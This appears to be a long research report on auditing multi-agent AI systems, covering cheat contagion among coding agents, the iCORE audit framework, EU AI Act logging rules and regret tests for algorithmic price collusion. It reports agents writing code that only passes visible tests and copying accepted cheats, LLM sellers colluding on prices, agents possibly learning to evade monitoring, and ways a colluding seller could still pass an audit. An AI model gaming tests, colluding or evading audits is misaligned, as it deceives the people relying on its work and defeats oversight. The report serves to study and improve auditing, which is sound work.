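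When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which the system labelled as accepted if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap could arise because some problems are more likely to lead to cheating, so Vaid also planted cheats among the earlier submissions. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The starting rate of 44% was high because these agents had read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

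Cheating here harms the person who wanted working code but doesn't lower a teammate's score, so this isn't a social dilemma among the agents. It is still a failure of stability, because a small change in one agent's behaviour overturned what most of the others did. In population terms, honest work didn't resist a newcomer. Only cheats were accepted, so the agents had stayed honest partly because none of them had yet seen a cheat succeed, and evaluating each agent alone would have missed this.

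The same weakness appeared in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled submissions from six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of cheating agents grew from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share of cheating agents at 12%.

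When agents were shown a note that an audit had reversed the original acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without the note. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats also cheated. They may have done so because the rejected cheats showed them a method that passed the test.

Not every model was susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. How strongly cheating spreads outside such experiments is also less certain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which the agents that learned exploits from others had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

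All the models in these experiments had fixed weights, and the effect faded once agents could no longer see the cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Deleting a cheat from the shared record might therefore work better than marking it as rejected, although Vaid didn't test this. The owner would have to keep a copy of the original, because an auditor couldn't trace the source of the cheating from the cleaned record alone.

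## What must be recorded so that learned coordination can be reconstructed?

An auditor may be unable to explain a failure even if nothing has been deleted from the log. Suppose the manufacturer uses three agents to prepare the demand forecast for its supplier. The first agent drafts the forecast, the second checks it and finds an error, the first corrects it, and the third sends it to the supplier as "checked". The correction introduces a new error, and the manufacturer ends up with far too much steel. The messages show these steps in a sensible order, but they don't show whether any agent was supposed to check the corrected version, which agent that was, or why the third agent considered the old check sufficient.

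Existing logs may contain every message and tool call, but they don't connect these to the work that remains, the agent responsible for it and the evidence for marking it complete. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this an auditability gap in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (July 2026). They propose iCORE (Integrated Cooperation-Obligation Representation), which consists of a graph of what the agents did, a graph of the work they owed, and a map that links the two.

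### One task in three linked records

One of the study's test tasks has the same structure as the forecast: a draft, a check, a repair and a final result. Once the repair produces version 2, evidence about version 1 no longer counts.

The cooperation graph contains actions and artifacts, which are recorded outputs such as messages, plans and reports. Arrows lead from each action to the artifacts it produced, and from each artifact to the later actions that used it. In the forecast example, arrows lead to the sending action from version 2 of the forecast and from the report on version 1. An auditor can see from the graph that there is no report on version 2, but can't tell whether any agent was required to write one.

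That information is in the obligation graph, which lists each unit of work with its assignee, its dependencies and one of eight statuses: open, ready, blocked, closed, submitted, accepted, rejected or invalid. "Closed" means that an agent has finished the work, and "accepted" means that the work has also passed validation. Here the obligation "check version 2" is ready and assigned to the second agent, and "send the final forecast" depends on it. Agents can add obligations as they go, so the work doesn't all have to be planned in advance.

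The audit map links each action to the obligations it affects and names the operation, such as assigning, completing or verifying. It also stores certificates, each containing a claim, the evidence for it and the agent or tool that issued it. A validator, a checking procedure that the application's designer fixes beforehand, determines whether a certificate is valid. When the third agent tries to complete the final forecast, its certificate cites the check of version 1. The validator requires a check of version 2, so it rejects the certificate. The attempt remains in the cooperation graph, but the obligation doesn't become "accepted".

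The auditor now knows that the second agent was responsible, that version 2 was never checked, and that the third agent relied on an outdated report. In iCORE, private prompts and hidden reasoning count as evidence only if their effect appears in a recorded action or output.

### Work soundness and assignment stability

Zhang and colleagues define two properties that an auditor can compute from these records. A state is work-sound if every claim about the work that could still affect a decision traces to recorded actions, a permitted operation and currently valid evidence. The soundness score is the share of obligations that meet this condition, weighted by importance. If one of four equally important obligations rests on an outdated check, the score is 0.75.

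The paper proves that if the first state is sound and the system accepts only updates with valid evidence, every later state is sound too. This follows almost directly from the rule for accepting updates, and it doesn't guarantee that the validator is right.

Assignment stability concerns who does the work. Before the run, the designer decides how to score each agent's expected contribution to each obligation from 0 to 1, for example from its past success rate and its cost. An assignment is stable if no available agent scores more than ε higher than the assigned agent. Here ε is a tolerance, not the exploration rate. In one of the test tasks, the best agent for a review has a success probability of 0.88. With ε = 0.05, assigning the review to an agent with a probability of 0.84 would be stable, but assigning it to one with 0.80 would not.

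"Stability" here means only that no reassignment would help much. It doesn't mean that the assignment lasts, or that the agents would choose it themselves, as they would in a Nash-stable partition. Scores for finished work use only evidence that existed when the assignment was made, so an auditor can't fault a reasonable choice in hindsight.

Let s be the weighted share of stable assignments. Reassigning a stable obligation gains at most ε, and reassigning any other gains at most 1. The most that a complete reassignment could gain, called the regret, is therefore

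sε + (1 − s) = 1 − (1 − ε)s.

With ε = 0.05 and 80% of assignments stable, the regret is at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24. Most of this, 0.20, comes from the unstable fifth of the assignments, for which the bound assumes the maximum regret. The bound also adds up the obligations separately, so it doesn't account for the delays that would follow if the most capable agent got all the work.

### What the experiments tested

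Zhang and colleagues tested iCORE with teams of three agents. In 540 controlled episodes, a small neural network chose the agents' actions in six kinds of task, and the researchers introduced faults such as missing evidence or work sent to the least capable agent. In another 108 episodes, covering three of the tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the actions. This language model has half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

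The first two columns of numbers are F1 scores (1 is perfect) from the language-model episodes. The last two give the weighted share of required results that were correct.

| What the monitor used | Finding unsupported work | Finding better assignments | Correct results, language model | Correct results, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation graph | 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Obligation graph | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
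| Log of events, read by a judge | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| All three records, without intervening | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| All three records, with intervention | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The perfect detection scores are unsurprising, because both defects are defined by exactly the information in the three records. The partial monitors are more informative, because they show that the cooperation graph was useless for finding bad assignments and the obligation graph was useless for finding unsupported work.

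In the last row, the monitor diagnosed defects and proposed repairs. It compared the scores before and after each repair on the same set of obligations, so agents couldn't raise the scores by deleting difficult work. Compared with passive observation, this monitor raised the average of the two scores by 11.5 percentage points in the controlled episodes and 26.4 in the language-model episodes, and correct results by 15.1 and 31.0 points. Passive observation did no better than no monitor, so these gains include the benefit of intervening at all. Compared with the best partial monitor, correct results rose by about 12 and 17 points.

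When the researchers made the validators accept wrong results 65% of the time, correct results fell from 100% to 70%, but the average score barely changed, from 0.818 to 0.812. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have missed this drop.

The language model also had an easy task, since it only picked actions from a list that already included evidence templates. The paper assumes that all agents share one goal and don't act strategically. A supplier's agent with its own interests might issue a misleading certificate or understate what it can do, and these experiments don't show how well iCORE would work in that case.

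### What learning adds to the record

If an iCORE log contains every update, an auditor can restore each past state of the work by applying the updates in order, without running the agents again. But to find out why an agent began to defect, the auditor has to run the agent again under different conditions. That takes a record of everything that shaped its behaviour:

| What to record | Details | What an auditor can find out |
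|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Weights or ratings before and after each update, and the settings of the learning rule | When the strategy changed |
| Memory | Every read and write, including shared notes and files | Which past events the agent could see when it acted |
| Rewards | What each agent received, and any change in how its owner calculates it | Whether the incentives changed |
| Exploration | The exploration rate or temperature, and which actions were random | Whether a defection was an experiment |
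| Partners | The identity and version of each partner | Whether the agent faced a new partner |
| Random seeds | The starting values of the random number generators | Whether a rerun reproduces the original |

Partner identities are hard to record. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that it takes developers almost no effort to copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it with a new seed. A developer could do this to clear an agent's bad reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends permanent identifiers for individual agents, since two copies of the same model may behave differently after different experiences.

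### Replaying a change from cooperation to defection

Suppose agents A and B play the running example with δ = 0.8 and have cooperated for 1,000 rounds. In round 1,012, A defects, and it defects again in each of the next 15 rounds while B keeps cooperating. From the actions alone, A appears to have ended the cooperation.

According to the full record, B's owner installed a new version of B after round 1,000, and A's defection in round 1,012 was a random experiment. A is a Q-learner, and its ratings at the time still amounted to win-stay lose-shift. After mutual cooperation, it rated cooperating at 0.80 and defecting at 0.73. After defecting alone, it rated defecting again at 0.66 and cooperating at 0.53. These ratings were accurate for the old B, which also played win-stay lose-shift.

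The auditor restores both agents to their state after round 1,000, loads the random seeds and runs the game three times:

| Change to the rerun | What happens after round 1,012 |
|---|---|
| None | A defects 15 more times, as in the record |
| B's old version is back | Both defect in round 1,013 and cooperate from round 1,014 |
| A's experiment is left out | Both keep cooperating |

The unchanged rerun confirms that the record is complete enough to reproduce what happened. The other two reruns show that the breakdown required both B's update and A's experiment. The old B would have retaliated for one round, but the updated B cooperates whatever A does. A's experiment therefore earned a high payoff, and win-stay lose-shift repeats an action that earns a high payoff.

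A's strategy had not changed when it began to defect, but learning then reinforces the new behaviour. With a learning rate of 0.1, round 1,013 raises A's rating for defecting again from 0.66 to

0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.667.

If B never retaliates, this rating gradually approaches 1. Without the rewards and the learning rate, the auditor could not check this calculation.

This kind of rerun requires access to both agents. If the auditor has only A and a list of B's past actions, the replay works until A does something it didn't do originally. From then on, B's recorded actions no longer apply.

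An auditor may also be unable to repeat a language model's run exactly, because the vendor may have withdrawn that version, and even the same version may not produce identical text on different hardware. The auditor can instead run each condition many times and compare how often the agents defect. Liu and colleagues did this when they replaced old rounds in the agents' prompts with invented records of cooperation. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar tests in which the auditor disrupts or removes some of the agents' communication and checks whether they still coordinate.

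### Logging by default

Nobody can rerun an episode that the system didn't log, so several proposals from 2026 would make logging a standard feature. Idowu and colleagues want platforms to record all messages with their timestamps and routing, all actions (such as bids and tool calls), and all memory reads and writes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for recording the agents' reasoning, including plans they rejected, and for protecting the logs against tampering.

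Current practice falls short of this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) concludes that publicly available systems are not ready for audits under their default settings and that missing logs are normal in real deployments. It describes a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text after the identity labels are gone, but the method can't recover who communicated with whom. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), some existing tools record messages between agents, others record prompts and outputs, and others record the permissions behind each action.

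Complete logs may not be enough to reconstruct coordination if nothing links them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that each log their decisions in a separate database. An investigator can't reconstruct how one agent's decision became another's input, even if each log is thorough. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every claim an identifier and storing with it the subtask, the responsible agent and the identifiers of the claims it came from.

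Agents can also coordinate without sending messages. *Transect* (2026) examined an evaluation in which agents worked through shared files. It matched each access to earlier writes and found 922 links across 131 sessions, 346 of which connected one delegated sub-agent to another. The reconstruction preserves the order of events in the logs but not the time between them.

When agents belong to several organisations, somebody has to keep their logs consistent. The Singapore Consensus assigns this task to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents. The manufacturer and the supplier may not have such an operator, since their agents could exchange messages directly. In that case, they would have to agree in their contract on common identifiers and who keeps the combined record.

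*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a protocol for systems that revise their own coordination rules. It stores every version of the rules with the reasons for each change. Nobody can alter these logs afterward, and the operator can restore an earlier version. Agents that keep learning need similar records, but changes to their weights come with no stated reason.

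### What EU law will require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the logs should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is on the market and in use.

This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, starts it on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The purchasing agents would probably never fall under Article 12, because ordinary purchasing isn't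 among the listed uses.

The Act also leaves open what to log, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify a log of an agent's session. A technical standard is supposed to fill in the details, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) calls this circular because the official request for the standard refers back to the Act. The draft standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. By October, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

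Until the logging standard is ready, companies have to work out the details themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions to guide them, such as whether the logs include the model version and every call to an outside component. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that a log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 and still be of little use for human oversight, which the Act requires separately.

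The rules fit learning agents poorly. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that planned for its agent to keep learning might argue that a drift into defection is not such a change. The Act also treats a chain of models and tools as a single system with one provider, and Article 12 doesn't require two companies to link the logs of agents that deal with each other.

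Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short to explain learned behaviour. In the earlier example, a rumour taught both purchasing agents to defect, and they kept defecting after their incentives returned to normal. If the rumour spread eight months ago and the companies keep logs for six, the remaining logs contain normal incentives and constant defection, but not the rumour that caused it.

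### Costs in storage and privacy

Keeping every version of a learning agent can take a lot of space. A Q-table with a memory of one round has eight numbers, but a language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a full copy after each of 130 daily updates would require about 18 terabytes. The owner could save only the first version, the training data and the seeds, and recompute the later versions when an auditor needs them. This takes much less storage, but it works only if the training can be repeated exactly.

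Logging itself adds less overhead. In the language-model episodes of Zhang and colleagues, auditing with iCORE took 17% more time than passive observation, partly because repairs added steps. Reading the logs may be the larger problem. Idowu and colleagues expect large systems to produce more data than traditional auditing can handle.

Detailed logs may also contain personal data, prices and business plans. Data-protection law still applies under the Act, and activemind.legal's *Article 19* page shows that logs must be kept for at least six months unless that law provides otherwise. A company may therefore have to delete information that an auditor would need for an exact rerun.

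Who can read the record matters as much as what it contains. Firms find it easier to collude when they can observe each other's behaviour, so sharing the record with competing companies or their agents could encourage the collusion it is meant to expose. Idowu and colleagues also warn that agents with access to their own logs may learn to evade monitoring. They suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form stable cartels, which seems to conflict with permanent identifiers. An independent auditor could resolve this by keeping the list that matches pseudonyms to agents. The auditor could then test the combined actions and messages for collusion without showing any company its competitors' data.

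## Can collusion be detected from actions alone?

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, so an auditor may have nothing to examine except prices and sales. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for pricing algorithms. In their models, the competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price is the one that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. Keeping a price above the competitive level corresponds to cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and undercutting to defecting.

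High prices alone don't prove collusion. Costs or demand may be high, or a seller's software may have failed to find a more profitable price.

### High prices with and without punishment

In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learning agents repeatedly competed on price and consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that they typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Each agent could react to the previous round's prices. When one cut its price, its rival punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This pattern matters because many economists use "collusion" only for high prices that are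 sustained by rewards and punishments.

Meylahn and Schäfer note that critics argue the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning, particularly because exploration faded in these simulations.

Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain how Q-learners can cooperate with no punishment at all, much as they did in the single-round donation game of Geng and colleagues. The agents have no memory of past rounds, so they can't retaliate. Suppose two such agents play the running example, care only about the current round and learn at a rate of 0.1. Both rate cooperating at 0.80. Occasional experiments with defection, which earn 1, have raised their rating of defecting to 0.81. Both now defect and earn 0.1, so that rating drops to

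0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.74.

Neither agent cooperated in that round, so each still rates cooperating at 0.80, and both go back to it. Their errors are correlated because each agent's payoff depends on what both do. This pattern repeats in cycles of random length, and the agents cooperate most of the time. If each agent had also recorded that cooperating would have earned 0 in that round, its rating of cooperating would have fallen to 0.72, and both would have kept defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that the cycles disappear when agents update all their ratings at the same speed.

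An auditor who sees only steady high prices can't tell these two explanations apart. The rounds after a price cut are more informative. With an exploration rate of 0.1, each of two win-stay lose-shift players defects alone in about 5% of rounds, or about six times in 130 orders. Its partner defects in the next round 95% of the time, compared with 5% for an unconditional cooperator. Retaliation could become visible within months. It is harder to identify in a real market, because a competitive seller may also lower its price when a rival does. The auditor would have to show that the seller cut its price further than made sense for its own profit in that round.

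Evidence from real markets is ambiguous in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. In markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. The increase is consistent with both learned punishment and correlated errors.

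### Sellers built on language models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a pricing experiment with three to eight agents that each tried to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one agent pointed out that they all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny.

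Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the second is weaker evidence. Sellers with identical costs and products would also charge identical prices if they competed. If the wholesale price were 10, a matched price of 15 would suggest collusion, but a matched price of 10.01 would not. Anthropic reports neither prices nor profits, so the experiment doesn't show how much buyers would have lost.

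*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient language-model sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price in groups of two and 36% more in groups of three, but only 11% more in groups of four and 3% more in groups of five. Language-model agents did not sustain high prices against Q-learners, which couldn't interpret their pricing patterns. Tests in which copies of one model compete may therefore overstate the risk of collusion in markets where sellers use different software.

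Observers can also learn little about an agent's reasons from its prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model sellers reached high prices without instructions to collude. Prices rose further when the researchers planted concerns about price wars in the agents' reasoning. This suggests that the agents avoid price cuts partly because they expect retaliation.

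### Testing for regret

Under current US law, high prices are generally illegal only if the sellers agreed on them. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that doesn't require proof of an agreement. A seller passes if its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its competitors actually did.

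The test measures calibrated regret, the average gain an agent would have made by replacing each action, wherever it used it, with the best fixed substitute. Over n rounds,

regret = max over σ of (1/n) · Σ [uₜ(σ(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

- aₜ is the action the agent took in round t.
- uₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t if everyone else had acted as they did.
- σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge 8 whenever you charged 10, and keep all other prices".

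In the running example, an agent that replaces cooperation with defection gains T − R = 0.2 if its partner cooperated and P − S = 0.1 if its partner defected. Replacing defection with cooperation always lowers its payoff. An agent's regret is therefore 0.2 times the share of rounds in which both cooperated, plus 0.1 times the share in which only that agent cooperated.

| Behaviour of the two agents | Average payoffs | Regret |
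|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20 |
| Both play win-stay lose-shift, exploration rate 0.1 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.17, 0.17 |
| First always cooperates, second does so every other round | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.15, 0.10 |
| First always cooperates, second always defects | 0, 1 | 0.10, 0 |
| Both play always defect, exploration rate 0.1 | 0.14, 0.14 | 0.005, 0.005 |
| Both always defect, without exploring | 0.10, 0.10 | 0, 0 |

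The pair with the best joint result has the most regret, and the pair with the worst joint result has none. Exploited agents also have more regret than their exploiters, because regret measures the gains an agent missed, not the harm it did to others.

Regret is the same whether threats or correlated errors sustain the cooperation. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats this as useful because regulators can identify both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and those whose algorithms have learned strategies like tit-for-tat.

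### Why the test flags cooperation

The formula holds the partner's actions fixed, so it leaves out retaliation. Against a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.8, an agent that defects averages 0.28 instead of the 0.8 it would get by cooperating, yet the test counts every round of cooperation as a missed gain of 0.2. A different measure, policy regret, accounts for how others would have responded. Hartline and colleagues reject it for pricing because they regard high prices that depend on punishment as collusion.

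Nisan and Zerah study agents that learn to avoid any action that has nearly always earned less than some alternative would have earned in the same round. This class includes all algorithms that minimize calibrated regret. Nisan and Zerah prove that when two agents from this class compete in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used, their prices end up close to the competitive level almost all the time, even if the agents remember past prices. Q-learners can avoid this outcome because they also value profits from later rounds, and so can learn that a price cut reduces those profits.

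By the same reasoning, agents of this class would almost always defect in the running example. The foresight that lets sellers collude also lets other agents cooperate.

Forbidding such cooperation makes sense for competing sellers. For the purchasing agents, the same test could flag honest forecasts and punctual deliveries, because inflating a forecast or diverting stock would have earned more that day. The formula contains no term for customers or anyone else outside the game, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether cooperation is wanted. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem. They warn that penalizing all forms of coordination may make agents too cautious to cooperate where it would be useful.

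### What data the audit needs

Regret is easy to calculate in the running example because the payoffs are known. In a market, the auditor doesn't know how much a seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. Hartline and colleagues therefore require, for each round, the price charged, the quantity sold, and the algorithm's probability of choosing each possible price. The auditor doesn't need to see competitors' prices or the algorithm's code.

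The auditor estimates sales at a given price by taking an average over all rounds. Each round with that price counts as its sales divided by the probability of choosing the price, and every other round counts as zero. For example, if a seller charges 8 in 5% of rounds and sells 0.6 units each time, each of those rounds counts as 0.6/0.05 = 12. The average over all rounds is then 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which matches the actual sales at that price.

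The 2024 version works only if the algorithm has some chance of choosing every price in every round. Sellers can meet this requirement by occasionally choosing a price at random, which slightly lowers their profit. But some sellers have good reasons to avoid certain prices, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement. It assumes that a price the seller could not have chosen in a round would have sold as much as the next lower price it could have chosen, or the maximum amount if there was none. This gives the highest regret consistent with the data. A seller that always charges the same price will normally fail, because it has to experiment enough to rule out that a higher price would have sold just as well.

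The regulator sets a target r for regret. A seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r. With enough data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with high probability, and one whose regret is at least 2r fails with high probability. There is no guarantee in between. The number of rounds that suffices is

n ≥ 2 · ln(2k²/f) · (k · M/r)² · (1/q + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, M the highest price, f the accepted probability of a wrong result, and q the lowest probability with which the seller uses any price it might choose.

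In the running example, setting r = 0.04 means that every cooperative pair in the table should fail and pairs of defectors should pass. If the two actions are prices with a maximum of 1, and f = 0.05 and q = 0.05, which corresponds to an exploration rate of 0.1, the formula gives about 11 million rounds. At one order per working day, the purchasing agents would need about 43,000 years. With ten prices, each used at least 1% of the time, the number rises to about 10.6 billion rounds.

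These are worst-case guarantees, and a less cautious analysis might need far fewer rounds. Still, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

With less data, an auditor can look for warning signs instead. Idowu and colleagues describe statistical screens for public procurement, based on how bids are distributed and whether bidders seem to take turns winning. Machine-learning models that use these screens can work outside the country whose data they were trained on. A suspicious pattern then leads to closer investigation. However, researchers developed these screens for human cartels, and learning agents may leave different patterns.

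### When the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs

The most profitable price depends on what the product costs to make. Suppose a seller charges €10 and sells 50 units a day, but would sell 70 at €8. If each unit costs €2, the seller makes €400 a day but would make €420 at €8, so it has regret. If each unit costs €4, the seller makes €300 a day and would make only €280 at €8. The higher price is more profitable whenever a unit costs more than €3.

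The auditor therefore calculates regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest result. This protects honest sellers with high costs, but it lets some colluding sellers pass. In the example, the seller passes if the range includes €3, even if its true cost is €2.

Hartline and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen even if nobody lies about costs. They simulated two Q-learners without memory for a million rounds, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the agents mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65. The first agent's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, that agent would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor thought a cost of 0.3 was plausible. This comparison leaves out the margin of error, and with the margin from the formula,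 a million rounds would be far too few for any seller to pass.

The obvious remedy is to investigate what costs are reasonable in the market. Hartline and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require outside vendors of pricing software to log the costs that sellers enter.

### High prices without threats

A seller can pass the audit in a market where prices are far above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies markets where one seller uses a learning algorithm whose regret shrinks towards zero, and the other then picks a profitable strategy against it. The second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution without reacting to anything, so it makes no threats.

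Suppose two sellers have no costs, buyers pay at most 1, and everyone buys from the cheaper seller. Competition would push the price close to 0. The first seller is a learner, and the second randomizes its price between 0.37 and 1 so that the price is at least p with probability 0.37/p. The learner then earns about 0.37 a round whatever it charges in this range, because a higher price exactly offsets the lost sales. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the most profitable for the learner, so it settles there. Each seller then earns about 0.37 a round, and buyers pay 0.74 on average.

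Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a similar pair of strategies can be stable. If the learner minimizes calibrated regret, the other seller can use a fixed distribution for which neither seller would gain by deploying a different algorithm, so the two algorithms form a learning equilibrium. The researchers conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include cases without explicit threats.

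Hartline and colleagues reply that their audit would catch the second seller. In the example, that seller could have earned almost 1 a round by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its regret is about 0.63. Prices can't stay above the competitive level if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree that both must meet this condition. The reply works only if the regulator audits every seller, because an audit of the learner alone would find nothing wrong.

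It also requires calibrated regret. External regret, a weaker measure, only compares what a seller earned with what the best single fixed price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn the second seller more, so it has no external regret. But it would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so it does have calibrated regret. In the running example, the two measures always agree because defecting is the best substitute for cooperation whatever the partner does.

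### Could regulators ban information exchange instead?

Some lawmakers want to regulate how pricing algorithms work or communicate, instead of testing the results. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites measures that California and New York enacted in 2025 and a bill in the US Congress. It argues that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would also prohibit algorithms that compete well.

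Their proof uses a learner with three actions, which earn 0.5, −1 and 0 in the first half of the rounds and −1, 1 and 0 in the second half. No fixed action averages more than 0, but a learner with no calibrated regret must average at least 0.25. It can do so only by adapting to changes in its environment, so its actions contain valuable information about the others' behaviour. Hartline and colleagues prove that this also happens between two learners in some games, for a broad class of learning algorithms.

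They concede that these games may not represent real markets. The result rules out any blanket ban that would leave good learning algorithms legal everywhere, but it still allows narrower rules, such as limits on vendors that combine competitors' confidential data. Hartline and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of such vendors.

### What a fixed window misses

The audit averages regret over a fixed number of rounds, while agents that keep exploring move in and out of cooperation. Suppose two agents in the running example spend 20% of the window playing win-stay lose-shift and 80% always defecting, with an exploration rate of 0.1. Their regret is about

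0.2 × 0.168 + 0.8 × 0.005 ≈ 0.038.

This is below the target of 0.04, so they will probably pass. If the window covered only the cooperative period, their regret would be 0.17 and they would fail. Even with ample data, an audit at this threshold is sure to catch cooperation only if the cooperation takes up more than about 46% of the window.

Averaging can also hide a mistake made during only part of the year. Suppose a seller charges €10 all year. Charging €8 would have raised its daily profit by €20 in the first half of the year and lowered it by €20 in the second. The replacement rule has to apply to the whole year, so this change shows no average gain, even though the seller overcharged for six months.

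Passing an audit also doesn't show that a seller's algorithm will never collude. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one. If the competitive program runs, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. Agents that keep learning pose a similar problem even when no one intends to collude, because by the next month they may no longer use the strategies they used during the audit.

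Repeated audits of shorter periods would catch more of these changes, but each audit would have less data. Cutting the period to a quarter of its length doubles the margin of error. In their 2024 paper, Hartline and colleagues left open whether an audit could run continuously, without a regulator fixing the number of rounds in advance.

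## What do agents' messages add to an audit of their actions?

Prices can show that two sellers charge too much, but not whether they agreed to, so an auditor who looks only at actions may take a mistake for collusion. If the agents' messages include one agent's proposal of a minimum price and another's acceptance, the auditor has evidence of an agreement and knows who took part. But agents don't always do what they say, so an auditor who reads only messages may accuse them of a plan they never carried out.

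*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares messages and actions as evidence of collusion in teams of language-model agents that should all pursue one stated goal. Collusion here means that some members coordinate in a way that leads the team away from that goal.

### Measuring collusion in actions

The designer specifies in advance what every combination of actions is worth, so the auditor, unlike one studying a market, doesn't have to estimate what other actions would have earned.

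One of the three test environments imitates Jira, software that development teams use to divide up work. Each agent plays an engineer with certain skills and limited time. The agents exchange messages for several rounds, and then each claims at most one task. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the claimed tasks, and falls with their cost and if two agents claim the same task. A task costs an agent more if it doesn't match the agent's skills or takes more time than the agent has. Each agent knows only its own costs, so the team needs messages to divide the work well. In one conversation, an agent that could do a review at a cost of 1.75 learned that a colleague could do it for 1.12, and suggested that the colleague take it.

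The audit uses four quantities:

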